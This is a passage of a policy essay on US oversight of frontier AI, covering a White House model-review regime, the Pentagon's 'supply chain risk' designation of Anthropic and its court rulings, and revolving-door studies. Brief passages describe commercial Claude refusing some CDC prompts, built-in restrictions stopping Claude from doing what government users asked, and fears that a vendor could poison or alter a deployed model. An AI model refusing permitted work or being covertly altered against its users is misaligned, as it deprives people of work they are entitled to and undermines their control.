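The use of trusted partners is the best evidence for fusion, but there is too little evidence to establish it. The list of partners is not public. About 20 companies got GPT-5.6 early, and some American infrastructure operators got Mythos 5. Heath reports that one law firm noticed the order contained no criteria and advised clients to approach the agencies "proactively" to be well placed for selection. Companies that follow such advice will be competing for officials' favour. So far, however, early access has not given partners control of a market. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 to themselves for 12 days, which might help a security team a good deal but is a short time to drive a competitor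 out of business.

Mythos 5 comes closer to what Heath feared. Anthropic had its own programme, Glasswing, for selected partners. When the controls ended, the company said it would "coordinate with the government" to extend the model to more partners, at home and abroad. Anthropic now shared decisions about its own customers with the state, and this arrangement had no published end date.

The companies' reactions fit coercion better. Anthropic publicly criticised the government while obeying it. OpenAI called its restricted launch bad news, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some in the industry longed for the kind of regulation Biden had favoured. Heath had expected ad hoc White House decisions to "suit insiders just fine", since insiders can influence them. But by the end of June, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two most obvious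 insiders, were not behaving as if such decisions suited them.

An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would press for compulsory evaluations. Heath thinks large developers want these because government approval makes them look responsible and keeps competitors out. A company could want predictable tests for that reason and still hate a sudden telephone call from the White House. But it could also want them because they are easier to plan for, and we cannot tell which from its public statements.

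On balance, the coercion reading better explains the events of June 2026. The state opposed two companies whose interests it shared, contrary to the fusion objection's last premise that a state will not do this. The government also met most of the definition of a check, since it refused the companies something they badly wanted and suffered no obvious harm as a result. It was weaker at finding out what the models could do. The warning about Fable came from another company's researchers, and officials acted on it, if Anthropic's account is right, without a written technical case. That supports the objection's first premise, that overseeing these models takes knowledge the companies hold.

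Even if the review is coercion, it does not give the public the say that some people hoped regulation would bring. Power over releases passed from company executives to a few officials, whose criteria are as hidden from voters as the companies' were. Coercion can also become fusion if the companies begin to gain from it, and by August the invited companies had gained one advantage, knowledge of rules that their competitors could not read. Conner imagines worse, such as a president who holds back one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that this happened, but secret rules would make it hard to detect.

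### Defenders of the review, and what they would change

Some specialists think the review was overdue. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, writing in Just Security, called the NSA's benchmark worthwhile but thought the order's main flaw was that developers could ignore it, since a voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". A shorter version of her argument, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, treats a government test for dangerous capabilities as the foundation any compulsory system would need, and as a stronger foundation than Biden's order provided. Experts writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* also welcomed the order as a first step. One of them, Vinh Nguyen, expected the definition of a covered model to be the hardest part to get right, and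 the reported framework supports that prediction.

These defenders see the problem as the secrecy and the missing statute, both of which Congress or the White House could fix. Anthropic agrees at least in part. In its statement of 12 June, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

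Publishing the criteria would be the simplest change. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. Mayer Brown thinks the Commerce Department could do something similar under export law by listing the technical features that concern it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends relying on evidence that others can verify rather than on trust in institutions. Such changes would weaken the objection's third premise, that mutual dependence gives regulator and company common interests, because a developer that can read the rules depends less on good relations with the White House. Publishing the trusted partners' names and the qualifications required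 of them would have a similar effect, because an excluded bank could then ask why a competitor had been let in.

The Center for American Progress wants judicial review of any restriction, along with mandatory disclosure and perhaps a power for Congress to override the president. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of model weights should come with the protections American law gives to speech, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Courts would have been useful to Anthropic in June, but they would do less about fusion, because companies do not sue the government for being too lenient with them. Judicial review would therefore answer the fourth premise, that the two sides will not oppose each other, only if the law also let an approval be challenged by outsiders such as competitors or groups representing people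 the model might harm.

An act of Congress could go furthest. If it required developers to submit their models, reviewers would no longer depend on goodwill for access, which would address half of the first premise. They would still need people who understand the models, many of whom work for the companies. Congress could also specify when the government must refuse a release, so that an official who approved it anyway would be breaking the law. The bills now before Congress mostly do less. The Great American AI Act would require transparency and security tests in addition to audits. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents, but would not give them power to act on a particular model. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are early attempts to define when the government may restrict a model.

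None of these proposals does much about the second premise, that the state overseeing the companies also wants their products. This makes the NSA an awkward choice of assessor, because it belongs to the Defense Department and breaks into foreign computer systems as well as helping to protect American ones. Thirty days with an unreleased model that is unusually good at hacking gives the agency time to test it, but the agency might also want to keep using the model or keep others from having it. In 1974 Congress dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear power by moving safety regulation to a separate agency. Doing the same here would require an assessor outside the intelligence services, which would need to hire its own hacking experts.

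## Pentagon contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a large customer of AI companies. In 2026 it had a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government declared the company a risk to national security.

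### What the contracts are worth

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), so it could bring in at most about $100 million a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026, a figure projected from recent sales. The share was far smaller for Google.

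The indirect business is worth much more. Defence contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government, and many other firms want to protect their own government work. Anthropic told the court that losing all business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most the Pentagon's award could pay in a year. Anthropic was suing over its losses and so had reason to estimate them high, but the government offered no evidence against the figure.

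Companies also seem to value the relationship for its own sake. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. By then American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude for about a year and, since March 2025, Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

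Anthropic's rivals also wanted classified work. In the last week of February 2026, xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok models in classified systems for any lawful purpose, and OpenAI announced its own agreement a few days later.

### How a sale can weaken the standards of both sides

A government that relies on a model for its daily work has something to lose if a regulator withdraws it. The Pentagon faced this problem even while it was removing Anthropic as a supplier. It called Claude a risk to national security but gave itself six months to stop using it.

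Military customers may also want a different product than safety officials do, because a model's refusals get in the way of dangerous work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, which was reasonable because the agency needs to study diseases. Meanwhile, the same government's testers were looking for ways to make models refuse more reliably. A department that wants fewer refusals is a poor judge of whether a company has enough safeguards.

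The companies relaxed their own rules before they won most of the large contracts. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise, made after employee protests, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Anthropic also loosened its terms, and by January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

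The timing fits the suspicion that companies rewrote their rules to sell to the military. It also fits Google's stated reason, that democracies should lead in developing AI, and executives can sincerely come to believe something that is also good for business. Either way, nobody outside the companies had to approve these changes, so a company's rule on military use lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

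### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a new contract term letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

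Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. The company also thought AI could enable surveillance of Americans that "existing law was not written to address". If so, a promise to stay within the law would give them little protection.

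The Pentagon's case was about who should decide how the military uses AI. Its head, Pete Hegseth, had ordered in January that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term, and he later accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, made the point more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute's response to the California ruling. He argued that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what their equipment will do. This resembles Bengio's argument for regulation, that elected governments should make such decisions instead of company executives. It is a good argument for the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere, but a much weaker one for punishing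 a company that declines to sell on the Pentagon's terms.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but added that other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government if it did not accept the term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial production, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were at odds, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the country and the second that the country needed it.

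Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Within hours OpenAI announced its agreement for classified systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater", though as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

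Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation came afterwards, dated 2 March. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, which use the phrase "supply chain risk" in somewhat different senses. Anthropic could challenge his use of one in a federal district court in California, but Congress had reserved cases under the other for the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The company sued in both courts on 9 March.

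| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on the military's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
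| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism | The government acted on a refused contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin examined whether Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, a concern Michael had raised in his memorandum. The company gave evidence that once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what soldiers type into it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. The government did not rebut this evidence. It argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, and conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than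 any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. She found that it had violated free speech and due process, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his presidential powers. She also found no sign that the Pentagon had considered a milder measure, although the law required it to. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had told the appeals judges in May that the Pentagon could instead simply not buy the product.

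The appeals court was more willing to defer to the military. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing wartime purchases. In September the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something. By that definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version to follow the company's principles.

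The majority in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) also said that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also pointed to a dispute over a military operation abroad, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies, from press reports in the court record, as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation, and Michael thought the company might make its software stop working. Lin gave the episode little weight because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object.

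The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but they disagreed with her about motive. The majority thought the refused contract term was the whole cause. Hegseth's ultimatum was indeed about that term, and the government had tolerated Anthropic's safety campaigning for years. However, Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown, which makes it difficult to believe that Anthropic's public statements made no difference.

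Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the 2018 law for deceptive and subversive acts, not for openly stated contract terms. She warned, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, that any company replacing Anthropic would have to give Hegseth what he wanted or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic, makes a similar complaint on behalf of contractors in general. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary rather than Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind.

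On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, since the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

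### The case against fusion

Anthropic and the government had common interests in the fusion objection's sense. The company had sought military work, loosened its rules to get it and supplied a product the Pentagon admired. It still refused a demand from its most powerful customer, even though refusing could cost it billions, and then sued. This is the best evidence against the objection's last premise, that a state and a company with shared interests do not oppose each other.

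Much of the industry took Anthropic's side. Trade associations filed briefs for the company in the appeals court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. The employees had nothing obvious to gain from defending a competitor, though the trade associations were also protecting their members from the same treatment. Of the many outside briefs listed in the opinion, only Thayer's supported the government.

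The government also did not act as a single partner. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, senior White House officials held what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks about its new Mythos model. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using the model, Anthropic's best. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on the company's models. By early September Michael was still insisting publicly that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

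### The case for fusion

Supporters of the objection can reply that who supplies the military afterwards matters more than one dispute. A state that excludes suppliers who set limits will end up with suppliers who do not, even without collusion. The best evidence for this reply is Hegseth's statement to Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it, OpenAI's announcement on the same day as the ban, and the order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

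One company's refusal may achieve little if others can replace it. Suppose Anthropic has three such rivals, and each would independently refuse an unlimited contract with probability *r*. The Pentagon then finds at least one willing supplier with probability 1 − *r*³. If *r* is 0.8, that probability is about 49 per cent. If the punishment of Anthropic frightens the others and *r* falls to 0.5, it rises to about 88 per cent. Companies that refused together would do better, but they are competing for the same work.

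How far this has happened depends on what OpenAI agreed to. If Altman's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had punished Anthropic for demanding. That would support Lin's view that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and it would mean that limits on military use remained after the Pentagon changed suppliers. If Amodei was right about the safeguards, the limits disappeared and a more obliging company got the work. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

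The government coerced Anthropic, which got nothing in return for its losses and did not comply willingly. Fusion would fairly describe the relationship between the Pentagon and the companies that took the work on its terms, if they help it do things the public would otherwise have prevented and receive contracts and protection in exchange. The evidence so far shows that the government has tried to create the conditions for such a relationship, but does not yet show what the replacement suppliers have allowed.

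Even if the fusion reading is right about the Pentagon, it is an odd reason to reject the regulation of AI companies. The government's leverage came from its purchases and from laws about suppliers, neither of which depends on an AI regulator. More legislation might even have prevented the dispute. The phrase "all lawful uses" is alarming mainly because the law barely restricts some of those uses, which left a private contract as the only limit. If Congress restricted autonomous weapons and AI surveillance by statute, a company would not have to defend those limits alone, and the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing supplier.

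One good reply from critics of regulation is that the power to approve or delay releases would give an angry official another way to threaten a company. A government willing to call an American company a saboteur over a contract term might also cite safety as a reason to delay its next model. This risk is another reason to keep the assessor of new models outside the Pentagon and to allow judicial review.

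### What the courts could check

Lin's court met all three requirements of a check, at least for a time. It learned what the government had done through the lawsuit, which brought out the emails and the thin memorandum behind the designation. Itrefused a government demand, and it survived. Lin also acted fairly fast, suspending the measures on 26 March, 27 days after they were announced. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner had moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. The government later argued that Anthropic had suffered little, since its valuation had risen and its federal contracts had not been terminated, but Lin replied that this was because of her order.

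The D.C. Circuit was equally independent of the company and the Pentagon, but it deferred to the military's judgement about security. A court's strength as a check therefore depends on how freely Congress has let officials invoke national security and how closely judges are willing to examine those claims. The two cases may go on for years.

Courts also act only when someone sues. Anthropic had a grievance, and the lawyers and money to pursue it. If a company and the Pentagon agree on a use of AI that the public would dislike, neither has a reason to go to court, and the people under surveillance may never learn enough to bring a case. Courts are therefore less useful when the state and a company cooperate, which is the situation the fusion objection describes, than when they are already in dispute.

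A victory would not restore the two limits either. Lin's ruling protects a company's right to refuse terms without being punished, but it leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. It is up to Congress to decide what the army may do with AI. In July, according to the courtroom report *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026), a defence bill for the next year contained a ban on designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. The ban would protect suppliers from that punishment, but the Pentagon could still give the work to a company that accepted its terms.

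## Staff moves between AI companies and government, and studies of industry influence

In June 2025, the month OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract, the US Army made one of the company's senior executives a part-time officer. Critics call the movement of staff between companies and the government offices that deal with them the "revolving door". According to the fusion objection, this is one way regulators and companies might come to share interests, since an official may have worked for the company or may hope to. Researchers have tested this idea on patent examiners and securities lawyers, with mixed results.

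### Technology executives as Army officers

The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* names the four executives who joined its reserve as lieutenant colonels. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. According to Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually do* (2025), the defense secretary's office had suggested such a unit about 18 months earlier, and the Army swore the four in before choosing any projects for them.

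The commissions required little time or training. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (Military.com, 2025) describes a two-week training course, partly online, and pay of roughly $10,000 a year, which Sankar promised to a soldiers' charity. The Army said at first that the four would serve one weekend a month and two full weeks a year, like other reservists. *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (Baker, 2026) gives the minimum as 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days, and reports that members could work remotely.

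In June 2026 the Army added three more officers to its Executive Innovation Corps. One came from the internet company Cloudflare, one from the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and one had formerly worked at the social network Reddit. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), the first four officers had influenced the Army's work on munitions supply chains, investment in its own arsenals, autonomous systems and defences against drones. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, also credited them with helping to adapt self-driving car technology for robots in the air and at sea.

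The Army explained its conflict-of-interest rules in more detail over that year. In June 2025 a spokesman said that the four would follow the same policies as other reservists and would not make purchasing decisions. Military.com found strong support for the idea among nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides, but nearly all of them criticised the launch, and the site reported that there was almost no systematic oversight of conflicts. MeriTalk reported that in July a political action committee, the Democracy Defenders Fund, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. In its letter, the committee alleged a risk of self-dealing but did not claim that any had happened.

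By June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) could report four safeguards:

- Members must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests.
- They file a confidential financial disclosure and take ethics training every year.
- A lawyer reviews each task before they do it.
- The law bars them from choosing suppliers.

These rules are serious, though the public cannot check the disclosures. The rules cover what members do for the Army, and do not obviously prevent an executive from selling to the Pentagon for an employer during the rest of the year. They also allow general advice. The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits* reports that the first members would advise the Army on acquiring more commercial technology. Such advice can persuade generals to buy more of what Palantir and its competitors sell, even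 if the officer giving it never favours Palantir.

The rule on financial interests, if applied strictly, could also remove much of the reason for recruiting these people. The Army told Baker that members would concentrate on subjects such as cyber operations and AI. Yet Miller told DefenseScoop in January 2026 that Sankar could not deal with AI programmes as a reservist, and praised Sankar's help with managing talent instead. That restriction was proper, but it meant the Army could not use one of the best-known technologists in the defence industry on its AI programmes.

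Detachment 201 fits the fusion objection better than it fits regulatory capture, because the Army wanted the arrangement and gains from it. But the Army buys from AI companies and does not regulate them. The unit is good evidence that the state wants the companies' products and skills, but it provides little evidence about whether an office that tests or restricts AI models would treat the companies leniently.

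### Moves into and out of the offices that oversee AI

The American and British testing bodies have hired people from the companies whose models they test, including Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and, briefly, Collin Burns. In the other direction, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, later advised the AI company Mistral.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. They found ten instances of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of these, two in the United States and two in Britain, a public official still owned part of a company while in office. The sample cannot show how common such moves are, because reporters write about ministers and founders but seldom about mid-level engineers who leave a ministry for an AI laboratory.

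A list of moves also doesn't show whether anyone behaved differently because of them. A move could affect a regulator's decisions because an official hopes for a future job in industry, shares the industry's outlook, or carries knowledge from one side to the other.

### Hope of a future job

An official who wants to work for a company later may treat it leniently. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, describe the worry that officials trade lax supervision for well-paid jobs. The two sides need never discuss the trade, as long as officials believe that companies will favor those who helped them.

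The US patent office is a good place to study how staff moves affect government decisions, because examiners make many similar decisions and some later join companies whose applications they handled. Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018) describes a study of more than a million patent decisions, which found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the companies that later hired them.

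Other evidence makes it less likely that admiration for a company's inventions explains both an examiner's leniency and the later choice to work there. The working paper *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* reports that examiners were also lenient towards other prospective employers. The effect was strongest in years when companies were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions, whereas admiration should not depend on hiring. The patents in question also claimed broader rights, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests that the inventions were not unusually good.

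Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to respond differently to the prospect of a private job. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It tested whether lawyers were more lenient, to please future employers, or tougher, to display their skill. The overall results fitted the display of skill, though there was some evidence of lawyers currying favour.

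About a third of the SEC lawyers studied left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, which drew on an early version of the study. *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (Treasury & Risk, 2012) reported that lawyers who joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive before they left. They had more often referred cases to the Justice Department or named a chief executive as a defendant.

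The study measured cases that the SEC brought, so a lawyer who quietly let an investigation drop would not appear lenient in its data. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, makes the related criticism that this kind of statistical analysis may miss the revolving door's subtler effects. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) also reviewed later work and called the research on departing SEC staff "inconclusive".

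The two agencies probably differ because their employees' next employers want different things. A patent examiner may go to work for an applicant, which benefited directly from each patent the examiner granted. A law firm sells its ability to handle the SEC, so it wants someone who has won hard cases there, and strict enforcement brings it more clients. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) likewise concludes from the literature that the effect of the revolving door can vary by agency.

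AI testers resemble both groups. Like patent examiners, they may go to work for the company they have judged. But a company that hires a tester usually wants someone who can find flaws, and testers best show that ability by finding some. Because there are several frontier companies, a tester who writes a harsh report on one may lose it as a possible employer but impress the others. I expect the hope of a job to do less harm in technical testing, where other specialists can see a good result, than in decisions about whether to approve a release, where the company mainly wants approval.

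### Shared outlook and useful knowledge

Officials who want nothing from a company may still see its problems as the company does, because they trained in the same places and respect the same people. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, calls this cultural capture. It can work through identity, when regulators see people in the industry as part of their own group, and through status, when regulators look up to them.

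One way to look for a shared outlook in an agency is to check which backgrounds its staff lack. An author in ProMarket counted how many staff in the SEC's enforcement division had experience representing shareholders in lawsuits against companies. None of the upper or middle managers in January 2020 had this experience, and only five of the enforcement lawyers the author identified for 2019 did. Such a pattern can arise without any bargain over jobs, and it could affect which arguments sound reasonable inside the agency, though the count does not show that it changed the outcome of any case.

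A similar count for an AI testing body would compare how many staff came from frontier companies with how many came from places such as consumer groups, trade unions or hospitals. A body full of former AI researchers might be excellent at getting round a model's safeguards but slower to notice a harm that AI researchers rarely discuss. It would not necessarily be lenient, because many people leave AI companies over disagreements with them. The British institute, with several former company researchers among its leaders, published damaging findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

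The main argument for letting people move between AI companies and government is that they bring useful knowledge with them, which is also why Peter Evans wanted officials to have ties to industry. A former developer may also recognise what a company's vague answer conceals.

A company that hires a former government tester learns how the government tests models. It may use this knowledge to fix flaws earlier or to prepare a model for the specific tests it will face. The tester may also have seen competitors' unreleased models. Frontier companies therefore have their own reasons to want limits on which jobs testers take next.

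### What researchers have found about influence on AI policy

Staff moves are only one channel of influence, and specialists have not ranked them as the most important. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

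| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status: policymakers' regard for people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The researchers included the revolving door in their list of mechanisms, but it was not among these most common answers. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak rules or none, whereas in the classic theory of capture, large companies seek strict rules that keep out competitors. The interviews record expert opinion from before the American centre signed its first testing agreements, so they cannot show what happened afterwards.

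Birhane and colleagues tried to catalogue the channels more fully. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and developed a list of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and private meetings to sponsoring research and exaggerating what AI can do. The team then applied the list to 25 articles chosen at random from 100 that the experts had collected, and to 75 Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their disagreements together.

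Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances and found at least one in all but 11 of the articles. They say their results do not address whether any mechanism changed a regulation. The number describes what capture might look like in news coverage but does not measure how much capture there is.

The findings depend heavily on which articles were selected and how the labellers judged them. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Before discussion, the two labellers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. One of them marked a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, until the team decided that coercion required an explicit threat. The list of mechanisms also includes a government adopting the industry's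 way of describing an issue, which officials may do because companies influenced them or because they reached the same view themselves.

One study looks more directly at a single channel of influence, the written comments that American agencies usually invite from the public when they consider a rule. Legal scholars have worried that companies could use this process for "information capture", submitting so much technical material that regulators come to depend on the companies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether comments on AI fit this pattern. They collected comments from 40 consultations by ten federal agencies and removed short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and other unsuitable files, which left 2,664. They then used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked samples by hand.

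After controlling for comment length, Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Every group cited its own work, but a few organisations accounted for more than half of these citations. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

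This counts against one version of the claim that regulators depend on companies for knowledge, but it doesn't show that companies lack influence. A source can be cited without persuading anyone, and earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies can also give officials their best information in private, through testing agreements, meetings and former employees. The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing new models did not go through a public exchange of evidence that a researcher could count.

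### Cooling-off periods and the shortage of experts

The usual remedy for the revolving door is a cooling-off period, during which someone who moves between industry and government may not do certain work. US federal employees generally may not work on matters involving a former employer or client for one year after they join the government, according to CBS News. President Trump extended this to two years in his first term but has issued no ethics pledge in his second. For people leaving government, POGO describes an SEC rule that bars former senior officials from appearing before the agency on a client's behalf for a year, though they may still advise the client behind the scenes.

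The SEC's rule deters few people from joining the government, because it leaves them free to take industry jobs afterward. For the same reason, it would do little about AI testers who leave for AI companies. An engineer can be useful to an AI company without ever speaking to the government, whereas a lawyer's value to a new employer may lie partly in appearing before former colleagues.

A ban on joining any frontier company for a year would be stronger. It would make hope of an immediate job less tempting and let some inside knowledge go out of date. It would also make a government post much less attractive to the people whom testing bodies most need. Suppose a specialist works for the government for *T* years at a salary of *w*, and then has to wait *c* years without pay. Average pay over the whole period is

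*w* · *T*/(*T* + *c*).

Working for three years and then waiting one year unpaid would cut average annual pay by a quarter over the four years. At £145,000, the top salary the British institute advertised in 2025, the average would fall to about £109,000. With a two-year stay, the cut would be a third. The loss of skill might matter more than the money, since a researcher who spends a year away from frontier models returns to a field that has changed.

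The government could pay people while they wait. If the British institute had 100 specialists on the top salary and a third of them left each year, this would cost about £4.8 million, or 7 per cent of its £66 million budget, which seems affordable. The American centre would find it harder, because paying ten departing testers $200,000 each would use $2 million of a budget of about $15 million.

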